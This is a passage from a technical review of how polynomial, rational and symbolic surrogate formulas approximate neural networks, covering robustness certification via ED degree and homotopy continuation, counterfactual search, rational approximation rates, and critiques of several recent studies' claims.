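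At the nearest point of a smooth surface, the line from $u$ meets the surface at a right angle. Other points can satisfy the same condition. Take the boundary $\frac14x_1^2+x_2^2=1$, an ellipse, and the input $u=(0.5,\,0.2)$ inside it:

| Point on the ellipse | Distance from $u$ | Compared with neighboring points |
|---|---|---|
| (0.62, 0.95) | 0.76 | nearest |
| (0.72, −0.93) | 1.15 | nearest |
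| (1.99, −0.10) | 1.52 | farthest |
| (−2.00, −0.05) | 2.51 | farthest |

A search that moves along the ellipse to ever closer points can get stuck at the second point and overestimate the margin by 50%. To be sure of the margin, one has to find all four points and compare them.

Algebraic geometers call the number of such points the *Euclidean distance degree* (ED degree) of the surface. They count complex solutions too, because the number of real ones varies with $u$ while the total is the same for almost every $u$. For a quadratic surface, the eigenvectors of the previous sections make the count easy. In coordinates along the eigenvectors, and with the origin at the center, a typical quadratic boundary reads $\sum_i\lambda_iz_i^2=1$. The right-angle condition gives $z_i = u_i/(1+\mu\lambda_i)$ for some number $\mu$, and substituting this into the boundary leaves one equation in one unknown:

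$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lambda_i u_i^2}{(1+\mu\lambda_i)^2}=1 .$$

Clearing the denominators produces a polynomial of degree $2n$ in $\mu$, so there are $2n$ candidates, as with the four points on the ellipse. For a generic surface of degree $d$, the general formula is

$$d\,\big(1+(d-1)+(d-1)^2+\dots+(d-1)^{n-1}\big).$$

At degree 2 every term in the bracket is 1 and the total is $2n$. At degree 3 the bracket is a sum of powers of 2 and the total is $3(2^n-1)$. The cubic formula passes two simple checks. With one input it gives 3, the number of roots of a cubic. With two inputs it gives 9, which is correct because the right-angle condition is also a cubic equation, and two cubic curves typically meet in $3\times3=9$ points.

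For images with 784 pixels, a quadratic surrogate has 1,568 candidates, all of which come from the one-variable equation above, whereas a generic cubic has about $3\times10^{236}$.

### Homotopy continuation

Above degree 2 there is normally no such shortcut, and the candidates are solutions of a system of polynomial equations. *Homotopy continuation* solves such a system by starting from an easier one. To solve $x^3-4x^2+8x-8=0$, for example, one can start from $x^3-1=0$, whose three complex roots are known, and change it into the target equation in small steps. At each step the algorithm predicts each root's new position from the tangent of its path, then corrects it with Newton's method. The three paths end at 2 and $1\pm\sqrt3\,i$.

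The paths run through the complex numbers because real roots can merge and disappear along a real path. Multiplying the starting system by a random complex number makes it almost certain that no two paths collide. With a suitable starting system, the method finds every isolated solution, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The analyst then discards the non-real solutions and keeps the nearest real one.

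Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, use this procedure to certify classifiers whose activation functions are powers, such as $u^2$ or $u^3$. For an input in class $c$, their algorithm computes the distance to each surface where $c$ ties with another class, and takes the smallest. They prove that the algorithm need not check whether a third class scores higher at the tie. If one does, its score must have passed that of $c$ earlier on the straight line from the input, so its boundary with $c$ is closer. Omitting these checks reduces the number of unknowns from $n+k-1$ to $n+1$, where $k$ is the number of classes.

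They also worked out how the number of candidates depends on the architecture. With one hidden layer of $h$ units, the smaller of $n$ and $h$ replaces $n$ in the formula. A network with 784 inputs, ten hidden units and cubic activations therefore has 3,069 candidates instead of $10^{236}$. A narrow layer also reduces the number in deeper networks. With three inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and quadratic activations, the ED degree is 36, compared with 52 for a generic surface of the same degree.

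They give the exact count for every quadratic boundary. It depends on the number $r$ of distinct nonzero eigenvalues and is at most $2r+1$. Keeping only the two leading eigenvectors of a quadratic surrogate therefore leaves at most five candidates, regardless of the number of inputs. A circle has two candidates because its eigenvalues are equal.

Most candidates are not real inputs. For random networks with one input and an infinitely wide hidden layer, the average number of real candidates at degree $d$ is $d/\sqrt{2d-1}$. At degree 10, an average of about 2.3 of the 10 complex candidates are real. With $n$ inputs, the average grows no faster than $d^{n/2}$, while the complex count grows as $d^n$. The algorithm still has to follow the paths to all the complex solutions, since nobody knows in advance which are real.

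Alexandr and colleagues also computed ED degrees for a form of attention without the softmax, whose outputs are cubic in its inputs. With two positions of five dimensions each, or ten inputs in total, the ED degree ranged from 20 for the most restricted version to 1,155 for the least restricted, compared with 3,069 for a generic cubic in ten inputs. Ten inputs was the largest case they tried, and they describe scaling to substantially larger architectures as a central challenge. One option is to train for simpler boundaries. On the XOR problem, a modest penalty during training turned a quadratic network's curved boundary into two crossing lines, which reduced the candidates from four to two.

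### A margin for the surrogate is not a margin for the network

These certificates are exact because the network is itself a polynomial. If the polynomial is a surrogate for an ordinary network, the same computation certifies only the surrogate.

The network with a hidden trigger from the previous section, $x_1-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\dots+x_{20}-19)$, shows how large the difference can be. Its surrogate $x_1$ had an $R^2$ of 99.99% on inputs of 1 and −1. Suppose each input can now be any real number and the sign of the output is the decision. Let $u$ be the point with −1 in its last position and 1 everywhere else. The surrogate's boundary, $x_1=0$, is at a distance of 1 from $u$. The network's decision changes at a distance of 0.25, because raising all the inputs a little activates the trigger.

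A certificate for the surrogate applies to the network only if there is a bound on the worst error, which $R^2$ doesn't provide because it is based on an average. If the surrogate and network never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ within some distance of $u$, and the surrogate stays above $\varepsilon$ there, then the network is also positive there. In the example, the error reaches about 35 within a distance of 1.

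Running the network at the surrogate's nearest boundary point can give an upper bound on the true margin, but not a lower one. If the network's decision there differs from its decision at the original input, the true margin is at most the distance between the two points, but it may be much smaller.

### Newton–Puiseux analysis

A surrogate fitted close to one input might give better distances. In *Newton-Puiseux Analysis for Interpretability and Calibration of Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, Migus (2025) tried this on networks with complex-valued weights and activations, which suit signals with a phase. He fitted a degree-4 polynomial in two complex inputs, $x$ and $y$, to the difference between two class scores, then studied the curve where the polynomial is zero.

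Near most of its points, such a curve is the graph of an ordinary power series. Where it crosses itself or comes to a sharp point, it splits into several branches, whose series may need fractional powers. The curve $y^2=x^3$, for instance, has the branches $y=x^{3/2}$ and $y=-x^{3/2}$ at the origin. The *Newton–Puiseux algorithm* finds the branches by balancing terms. One of Migus's examples is

$$2x^4+xy^2-y^5+x^3y^3=0 .$$

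Substituting $y=ax^\theta$ gives terms in $x$ with exponents $4$, $1+2\theta$, $5\theta$ and $3+3\theta$. For small $x$ the terms with the lowest exponent dominate, so at least two terms must share that exponent to cancel. With $\theta=\frac32$, the first two terms share the exponent $4$ and cancel when $a^2=-2$, which gives two branches. With $\theta=\frac13$, the second and third terms share the exponent $\frac53$ and cancel when $a^3=1$, which gives three more. Repeating the procedure on the remainder gives the later terms of each series.

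The algebra is sound, but the surrogates approximated the networks poorly. Migus examined five inputs from a synthetic task and ten heartbeats from a collection of heart recordings, all cases in which the network was unsure. The surrogate and the network agreed on the sign of the score difference for 49% to 69% of nearby points, while chance would give about 50%. The correlation between them ranged from 0.05 to 0.38, so even after rescaling, the best surrogate would account for only 15% of the variance.

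Two choices in the method probably contributed. Migus removed the constant and linear terms to force a branch point at the chosen input, but the linear terms hold the local slope, which largely determines how far away the boundary is. The polynomial also contains powers of $x$ and $y$ but not of their complex conjugates, so it can't take only real values unless it is constant, whereas the score difference is always real.

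Removing those terms also undermines one of the findings. A polynomial that starts with quadratic terms almost always has two branches, because a quadratic form in two complex variables splits into two linear factors. Migus found exactly two branches at all 15 inputs and reads this as confirming the two-sheeted geometry of the synthetic boundary, but nearly any network would have given the same count.

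To predict how far an input is from a change of decision, Migus calculated the distance at which the fourth-degree terms of the branches overtake the quadratic ones. He compared this with the distance at which the network's decision actually changed, for one fragile and one stable input from each data set:

| Input | Predicted distance | Observed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, fragile | 0.016 | 0.005 |
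| Synthetic, stable | 0.0035 | above 0.02 |
| Heartbeat, fragile | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Heartbeat, stable | 0.006 | above 0.02 |

In both pairs, the prediction ranks the stable input as more fragile. The abstract nevertheless gives an accuracy of 0.001 for these predictions. The observed distances are also uncertain, because the search covered three directions per input and stopped at 0.02.

The study also reports better calibration, meaning that the network's confidence came closer to its accuracy. The average gap between the two fell from 0.087 to 0.034 on the heartbeat data, which Migus attributes to the branch counts. Yet the procedure he describes divides all scores by a single number, about 1.63, chosen to fit held-out patients. This is ordinary temperature scaling, which doesn't require a polynomial, and the branch counts could hardly have guided it because they are always two. A later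 version of the study allows for kinks in the surrogate, adds a data set of radio signals and reports better calibration than standard methods.

### Removal as an integer program

For a text, the natural change is to remove words, so the problem is to choose which set of words to remove. There are about $3\times10^{33}$ ways to remove 20 words from a 400-word review, too many to try them all on the model.

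An additive surrogate makes it easy to choose which words to remove, because they are the ones with the largest coefficients. That choice can be wrong when words interact. Suppose a model's output is 2 if the text keeps both word 1 and word 2, plus 0.8 if it keeps word 3. The best additive surrogate gives the three words effects of 1, 1 and 0.8, so an analyst who can remove two words would remove the first two, and the output would fall from 2.8 to 0.8. Removing words 1 and 3 would lower it to 0, because word 2 adds nothing without word 1.

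A sparse Boolean Fourier surrogate includes the interaction, and finding its best removal is an *integer linear program*: a linear expression to maximize, with linear constraints and variables that must be whole numbers. Fast solvers exist for such programs when they are small. The parity functions look far from linear, but a standard trick deals with them. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the text keeps word $i$ and 0 otherwise. For each group $T$ in the surrogate, add a variable $p_T$ that is 0 or 1 and a whole number $k_T$, and require

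$$\sum_{i\in T}s_i=2k_T+p_T .$$

Then $p_T$ is 1 exactly when the text keeps an odd number of the words in $T$, so the parity function equals $1-2p_T$ and the surrogate's output is the linear expression $\sum_T F(T)(1-2p_T)$. Another constraint, $\sum_i s_i=n-r$, requires removing exactly $r$ words. The solver maximizes the expression and then minimizes it, and the analyst keeps whichever result is farther from the output for the full text. In the example, this procedure would choose words 1 and 3.

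ProxySPEX needs only about 200 coefficients, so the program stays small. Butler and colleagues report that solving it takes negligible time compared with querying the model and fitting the trees. In the removal tests described earlier, ProxySPEX's choices affected the model more than those of an additive fit. With the same number of queries, SPEX beat the additive fit only on movie reviews. On the other tasks, $8n\log_2n$ queries (about 28,000 for a 400-word review) were too few for SPEX to estimate the coefficients accurately, and solving the program exactly is of little use when they are inaccurate.

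The solver finds the best removal for the surrogate. Because it searches so many combinations, it tends to select those for which the surrogate overestimates the effect. Measuring the change on the model, as Butler and colleagues did, guards against this, but does not rule out a larger effect from another set of words.

### Searching the network directly

An analyst with access to a network's weights does not need a surrogate to look for a nearby input that gets a different decision. Researchers call such an input a *counterfactual explanation*. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know the smallest change that would have led to approval.

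The usual method is gradient search, which starts from the given input and moves in small steps that push the output towards the desired decision, with a penalty for distance. It works on any differentiable network, and running the network on the result shows whether the decision has changed. However, the search can stop at a boundary point that is closer than its neighbors but not the closest overall, like the one at distance 1.15 on the ellipse. It can also miss features that don't affect the local gradient. In the network with the trigger, the ReLU unit is inactive at $u$, so the gradient involves only $x_1$ and the search would move towards the boundary at distance 1, the same one the surrogate gave.

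For ReLU networks, Villani, Albini and colleagues give an exact alternative in *PICE* (2024). They divide the input space into the cells on which the network is linear, cut each cell where the decision changes, and find the nearest point to the input among all the pieces with the other decision. They prove that this finds the closest counterfactual whenever one exists. The trigger network has only two cells, and the method would find the boundary at 0.25.

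The same decomposition gives preimages, the sets of inputs that produce a chosen output. Within a cell the output is a linear formula, so the preimage there is a flat slice of the cell, the whole cell, or empty. For a single ReLU, output 1 has the one solution $x=1$ in the cell $x>0$, and output 0 has the entire cell $x\le0$ as its preimage. The only polynomial that is zero on that whole half-line is the constant zero, because a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots.

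The number of cells makes the problem difficult. Each hidden unit is either active or inactive, so a network with 21 hidden units has up to $2^{21}$, or about two million, patterns. Many are impossible, and the algorithm rules these out in groups. For example, if no input can produce a certain pattern in the first three units, the algorithm skips every longer pattern that starts with it.

Villani and colleagues tested the method on networks of this size, with three layers of seven units, and compared it with several gradient methods. The table gives the average distance to the counterfactual and the time taken, for data on census incomes and on loans:

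| Search | Distance, incomes | Seconds | Distance, loans | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.687 | 0.28 | 0.087 | 0.009 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.335 | 0.19 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| All cells | 0.064 | 64 | 0.015 | 42 |
| Only cells that contain data | 0.064 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.48 |
| Only cells found by random sampling | 0.507 | 0.71 | 4.53 | 0.67 |

Gradient descent always changed the decision, but it moved the input 6 to 11 times the minimum distance. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient method designed to find the smallest change that fools a classifier, came closer to the minimum. However, it failed on 12% of the incomes and 18% of the loans, and its average distances exclude those cases.

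Searching only the cells that contain data gave the same average distances as the full search in about a hundredth of the time, so the nearest boundary evidently usually lies in one of those cells. Random sampling around the input was much less reliable. On the loan data, its average distance was about 300 times the minimum, presumably because the samples often missed the cell containing the nearest boundary.

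The nearest counterfactual is not always the most useful. For the loans, it changed an average of 64 features, each by very little, which doesn't help an applicant. Allowing changes to only a few important features reduced the number to three, but the distance to the counterfactual rose from 0.015 to 2.13, and in 13% of cases no permitted change altered the decision. The nearest point also lies exactly on the boundary, so an applicant who falls slightly short of it gains nothing. Villani and colleagues therefore include an option to move the point a little farther in the same direction.

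Exact search needs the weights, and gradient search needs at least the gradients. An analyst who can only query the model has neither, but can still use a surrogate to find candidates. An analyst with access to gradients can also start a gradient search from each of the surrogate's candidates. On the ellipse, this has a better chance of reaching the point at distance 0.76 than a search from a single starting point, which may settle at 1.15.

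## What accuracy costs, and when another formula is cheaper

A surrogate with a high $R^2$ can still be very wrong on rare inputs. Suppose a surrogate leaves a fraction $v$ of the variance unexplained and is exact except on a fraction $p$ of the inputs. Its root-mean-square error on those inputs is then $\sqrt{v/p}$ standard deviations of the network's output. With an $R^2$ of 95%, that error is 2.2 standard deviations if the surrogate is wrong on one input in 100, and 22 if it is wrong on one in 10,000.

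### Average error, worst error and the cost of a kink

An analyst who needs a guarantee can choose the polynomial with the smallest maximum error on a range, instead of the one with the smallest average squared error. The usual test case is the absolute value $|x|$ on the interval from −1 to 1. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\frac12(x+|x|)$, a polynomial approximation of either function gives one for the other, and the error for ReLU is half the error for $|x|$.

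If $x$ is uniform on the interval, the least-squares quadratic is $0.188+0.938x^2$. It has an $R^2$ of 93.8% and is off by 0.188 at zero. The quadratic $x^2+0.125$ has a lower $R^2$, 91.3%, but is never off by more than 0.125. Higher degrees improve $R^2$ much faster than the worst error:

| Degree | $R^2$ of the least-squares polynomial | Its worst error | Smallest possible worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
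| 2 | 93.8% | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 98.4% | 0.117 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 99.9998% | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The last column is close to $0.28/n$ for degree $n$. *Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (Gosea and Antoulas, 2020) traces this rate to Sergei Bernstein's work in the early twentieth century. Halving the worst error requires doubling the degree, which is manageable with one input but difficult with many, because the number of terms then grows much faster with the degree.

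The reason is the corner at zero, where $|x|$ has no derivative. For smooth functions the error shrinks much faster, by a constant factor with each added degree, according to the standard theory that Huybrechs (2026) reviews in *How different is rational approximation from piecewise polynomial approximation?* The factor depends on how close the function's nearest singularity lies in the complex plane. For tanh on the same interval, the factor is about 3.4, set by the singularity at $i\pi/2$ that also limits the Taylor series.

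### Dividing one polynomial by another

A *rational function* is a ratio of two polynomials, and its degree is the larger of their degrees. The degree-2 function

$$r(x)=\frac{0.018+1.34x^2}{0.42+x^2}$$

stays within 0.045 of $|x|$ on the whole interval. A polynomial needs degree 8 to do as well.

In 1964 Donald Newman surprised other mathematicians by proving that the best rational approximation to $|x|$ has an error of roughly $e^{-c\sqrt n}$, for a constant $c$, instead of $0.28/n$. Newman's construction starts from a polynomial $p(x)$ that is a product of factors $x+c_k$, where the positive numbers $c_k$ crowd towards zero. The approximation is

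$$x\,\frac{p(x)-p(-x)}{p(x)+p(-x)} .$$

When $x$ is positive, every factor of $p(-x)$ is smaller in absolute value than the matching factor of $p(x)$, so $p(-x)$ is tiny compared with $p(x)$ and the fraction is close to 1. When $x$ is negative, the fraction is close to −1. The fraction therefore acts as a switch between $x$ and $-x$ that is imprecise only very near zero.

Stahl's *Best uniform rational approximation of $x^\alpha$ on $[0,1]$* gives the sharp rate, which for $|x|$ is an error of about $8e^{-\pi\sqrt n}$ at degree $n$. A worst error of 0.001 requires a rational function of about degree 8 or a polynomial of degree 280. For one millionth, the rational function needs a degree of about 25 and the polynomial about 280,000.

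Telgarsky (2017) extended this to whole networks in *Neural networks and rational functions*. The theorem covers ReLU networks whose units satisfy NN2Poly's ℓ1 limit on the weights. A rational function of degree proportional to $(m\ln(k/\varepsilon))^k$ is enough to approximate a network with $k$ layers of $m$ units to within a worst error of $\varepsilon$. The degree grows slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because $\varepsilon$ enters only through a logarithm, but it grows quickly with depth, because $k$ is the exponent. Adding fractions requires a common denominator, so the degree grows with every unit in a layer and multiplies from layer to layer.

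Telgarsky also proved that no conversion avoids this growth. Composing $k$ copies of the triangle function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, gives a zigzag that crosses the height $\frac12$ exactly $2^k$ times. A rational function $p/q$ equals $\frac12$ only where $2p-q$ is zero, and a polynomial with $t$ terms has fewer than $t$ positive roots, so a rational function with few terms misses most of the crossings. For $k=10$, a network of 20 layers with at most two units each computes the zigzag, but every rational function with up to 256 terms has an average error of at least $\frac1{64}$. The same bound holds for polynomials, which are rational functions with denominator 1.

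An analyst can avoid the growth by replacing each ReLU with a small rational function and not multiplying out the layers. *Data-driven discovery of Green's functions* (2022) makes these nested formulas even smaller by building each replacement from a chain of low-degree rational functions. But a nested formula has the same layers and weights as the network, so it is no easier to read.

A piecewise formula is another option. Two straight pieces reproduce $|x|$ exactly, and a ReLU network is itself piecewise linear. Huybrechs makes a fairer comparison with functions such as $\sqrt x$, which no finite number of polynomial pieces can match exactly. On these functions, piecewise polynomials and rational functions improve at similar rates, but the rational functions need far fewer coefficients.

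### Outside the fitted range

The table shows what happens when an analyst uses the formulas for $|x|$ beyond the interval from −1 to 1. The polynomials are the least-squares ones:

| Input | True value | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 10 | Rational $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.54 | 0.78 | 4.76 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.94 | −6.45 | 4,144 | 1.22 |

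The degree-10 polynomial has the highest $R^2$ inside the interval and by far the largest errors outside it. Its highest power, $x^{10}$, stays below 1 on the interval but exceeds 1,000 at $x=2$. The rational function has smaller errors outside the interval because it levels off at 1.34.

Far from the data, a network's behavior depends on its activation function. Along any straight line, a ReLU network has finitely many kinks and is exactly linear beyond the last one, while a tanh network approaches a constant. A polynomial that curves along that line eventually moves arbitrarily far from both, and a sum of sines and cosines keeps oscillating. A surrogate's values outside the fitted range therefore mostly reflect the analyst's choice of basis functions.

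### Symbolic metamodels

If one type of formula suits the network poorly, an analyst can search among many types. *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) does this with *Meijer G-functions*, a family that gives exponentials, logarithms, cosines and many other functions for different values of its parameters. Because the parameters vary continuously, gradient descent can move from one type of function to another. In practice, the surrogate is a sum of these functions, each applied to a single input or to the product of two inputs.

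The closed form was tested on four known functions of one variable. For three of them, cubic or quadratic polynomials already had an $R^2$ of at least 0.985, so the gain was small. The fourth was an oscillating Bessel function, $J_0(10\sqrt x)$, for which the closed form had an $R^2$ of 0.999 and the polynomial had −4.75.

That contrast is weak evidence about polynomials, because the −4.75 reflects a poor fit at too low a degree. A least-squares quadratic cannot have a negative $R^2$ on the inputs it was fitted to, since a constant would give zero. The best quadratic for this function on the interval from 0 to 1 has an $R^2$ of 18%, and the best polynomial of degree 5 reaches 99%.

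How readable a formula is depends on the reader. Alaa and van der Schaar suggest that physicists would accept a Bessel function as an explanation, while formulas for doctors might be limited to ordinary algebra. They also trained XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, to predict the five-year mortality of 2,000 breast cancer patients. It scored 0.833 on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the equation that doctors commonly use scored 0.762. They converted XGBoost to a formula and argue that clinicians could use the formula instead of the original model. But they don't report the formula's score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement it keeps.

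### Symbolic regression on parts of a network

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula by mutating and recombining candidates and keeping the short, accurate ones. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) applies it to individual parts of a network. The software records a part's inputs and outputs, then lists the most accurate formula it finds at each length. The user can replace the part with one of these formulas and continue training the rest of the network.

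The results are easiest to read when a simple law exists. In one test, a network learned the temperature along a rod from ten data points, with a penalty for violating the heat equation. The software returned $\sin(3.144x)\,e^{-1.981t}$, close to the exact solution $\sin(\pi x)\,e^{-1.974t}$. A polynomial of similar length would be much less accurate.

Far outside the training range, though, this formula describes the physics and not the network. The network has tanh units, so its output levels off, while the formula keeps oscillating. The network and formula also differed in a test on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The network predicted its training trajectory better, but the formula was much more accurate on average over 200 other trajectories. A scientist looking for the law would prefer the formula, but it would mislead someone who wants to know when the network fails.

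Tan and colleagues also asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to multiply three-digit numbers, and fitted a formula to its answers:

$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right).$$

For most values of $x_0$ the fraction is tiny and the formula gives the ordinary product. But at $x_0=132$ the denominator is almost zero, and the printed formula multiplies $x_1$ by about −527 instead of 132. Rounding of the printed constants may exaggerate this. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms in such formulas as systematic errors of the model. The search may instead have been fitting a few isolated mistakes, because the sine of a whole number of radians varies almost at random from one number to the next. Telgarsky rules out such blow-ups by requiring a denominator that is always positive.

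The software can also fit a formula around a single prediction, as LIME does with a linear model. Tan and colleagues tested five points from each of two regression data sets, measuring $R^2$ on new inputs nearby. The formulas had a higher $R^2$ than LIME at every point, but their median was 0.21, and their $R^2$ was negative at four of the ten points. LIME's lowest score was −74. A linear model fitted to the same neighborhood should not do that badly, so LIME, run with its default settings, was probably fitting a wider region than the test covered.

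Their largest experiment replaced feedforward layers with formulas in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers. To keep the search for formulas manageable, they first compressed each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8. Replacing the layer where the change did the least harm raised perplexity by 0.44 and speed by 2.4%. Replacing four layers raised perplexity by up to 3 points and speed by 9.8%. Using the formulas harmed the model less than skipping the layers.

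Compression alone, with the original layers still running, did worse than the formulas, though usually by a tiny amount. Most of the performance loss therefore comes from the compression rather than the formulas, which describe only the part of each layer that survives it. That is acceptable if the goal is to reduce the compute needed to run a model, but the formulas can't fully explain what the layers compute because they leave out whatever the compression removed.

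### Wavelet distillation

*Wavelets* are short wave-like patterns, each confined to one place and one scale. In *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021) use a trained network to design a wavelet for a particular scientific problem. They adjust its shape until it can reconstruct the data and the network's output is sensitive to only a few wavelet coefficients. Then they use those coefficients to fit a simple predictor to the real data.

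The cosmology task was to estimate the universe's matter density from simulated mass maps. The wavelet model had a typical error of 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for the network. The cell biology task was to predict from the glow of one protein whether a cell would take in an object. The wavelet model had an $R^2$ about 10% higher than the network's 0.237 and ran more than 200 times faster.

*Distilling neural networks into wavelet models using interpretations* (Ha, Singh and Yu, 2021) reports models with 9 and 10 parameters. The count of 10 presumably covers only the wavelet, since the linear model in the cell study takes 30 wavelet coefficients as inputs. The models are still very small, and the shapes of their wavelets make scientific sense. The wavelet in the cell study, for example, detects a slow buildup of the protein followed by a sharp drop, as biologists would expect.

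All these scores compare the wavelet model with the data. The network influences only the shape of the wavelet, and the final predictor is not required to match the network's outputs. A wavelet model that beats the network must disagree with it on some inputs, so it models the cells and the universe better but does not explain the network's mistakes.

### Smoothing the network first

A developer can train a network that is easier to imitate instead of looking for a more flexible formula. In *Teaching the Teacher* (2026, first published in 2025), Dhar, Fong and Motani add a penalty on the network's slopes during training and then fit a formula by symbolic regression. Across 20 data sets with 50 trials each, the $R^2$ of these formulas was on average 0.053 higher than that of formulas from ordinary networks. The median gain was about 0.03, and three data sets account for more than half of the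 total gain.

The smoother networks are less accurate. On California house prices, one setting of the penalty cut the network's average slope from 34.9 to 0.39 and its $R^2$ from 0.771 to 0.559. Symbolic regression applied directly to the data reached an $R^2$ of 0.427.

A formula obtained this way approximates the smoothed network, which can differ considerably from the original. In the house-price example, the original network's root-mean-square error is 0.48 standard deviations of the true prices, and the smoothed network's is 0.66. Even a formula that matched the smoothed network perfectly would therefore have a root-mean-square difference from the original network of at least 0.18 standard deviations.

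Whether this matters depends on which network people use. If a developer deploys the smoothed network or the formula itself, the explanation fits the system in use. If the original network is already making decisions, the analyst has to compare the formula with that network directly. Dhar and colleagues report $R^2$ values between the formulas and the true values, which do not measure how well the formulas match either network.

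### Complexity against faithfulness

A simpler explanation usually leaves out more of the network's behavior. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) use frequencies to measure both an explanation's complexity and its faithfulness to the network. They study *gradient maps*, which show how strongly each pixel affects an image classifier's score. These maps look grainy for ReLU networks, and many explanation methods smooth them, so in effect they explain a smoother function than the network.

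They measure complexity by the average spatial frequency of the map. They measure unfaithfulness by the *explanation gap*, which is the squared difference between the network's gradient and the smoother function's gradient, summed over inputs. The smoother function usually has no known formula, so they estimate the gap from the change in average frequency.

For one convolutional network, the raw gradient map had a complexity of 0.390. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, lowered this to 0.286, for an estimated gap of 0.104. Training a network with a smoothed version of ReLU gave raw maps with a complexity of 0.202 and a gap of zero by definition. This is another case of explaining a different network, so it does not escape the trade-off.

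The estimated gap also cannot detect shifts in position. If a method moved every map 50 pixels to the left, it would highlight the wrong parts of the image, but the average frequency would not change and the estimated gap would be zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity as an advantage, but it makes a small estimated gap weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Their definition of the gap is still useful for formulas because it compares slopes instead of outputs. A surrogate that omits a small, fast ripple can keep a high $R^2$ and still get the slopes badly wrong. An analyst who plans to read sensitivities from a surrogate should therefore check its $R^2$ and also compare its slopes with the network's.

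There is no neutral way to trade accuracy against length. Tan and colleagues used software that picks the formula with the largest drop in log error per unit of added length. For multiplication, it picked the formula with the sine, although the plain product $x_0x_1$ was also on the list. Showing the whole list, with the fidelity at each length, would let readers choose for themselves.

### Reading a formula with hundreds of terms

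The number of terms is a poor guide to whether people can read a formula. The degree-10 polynomial for $|x|$ has only six:

$$0.06+3.61x^2-12.03x^4+24.54x^6-23.79x^8+8.63x^{10}.$$

Few readers would recognize the absolute value in it. Large terms of opposite sign nearly cancel, so no single coefficient means much.

An orthonormal basis removes that problem, and a longer formula can then be easier to use. ProxySPEX keeps about 200 Boolean Fourier coefficients. If each squared coefficient were 20% smaller than the one before, the top ten would account for 89% of the surrogate's variance, so a reader could reasonably stop there. If all 200 were equal in size, the top ten would account for only 5%, and a list of the "most important interactions" would misrepresent the other 190.

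A reader may also need only a few of the terms. If a formula for a 100-word text has 200 terms of two words each, each word appears in four terms on average, so someone who wants to know what one word does can look up those four without understanding the whole formula. For other uses, nobody has to read the formula. A computer can use it to calculate Sobol indices or find the best set of words to remove from the text, as long as the formula is short enough to process.

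Accuracy scores don't measure whether people understand such formulas. Alaa and van der Schaar describe their formulas as understandable, but their main experiments measure fit and the ranking of inputs. Ha and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they worked with cosmologists and cell biologists and compared the wavelets with existing knowledge in those fields. Their work shows that experts can recognize a familiar pattern, but not that they could detect a wrong one. In their review of SPEX, Sanchez and Yu likewise rated shared understanding among users as unaddressed.

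A more demanding test would ask people to predict how the network's output changes when an input changes. Some would see the whole formula, and others only its ten largest terms or a few example predictions. Scoring their predictions against the network's outputs, not the formula's, would measure readability and fidelity together, so a formula that is easy to read but wrong would score poorly.
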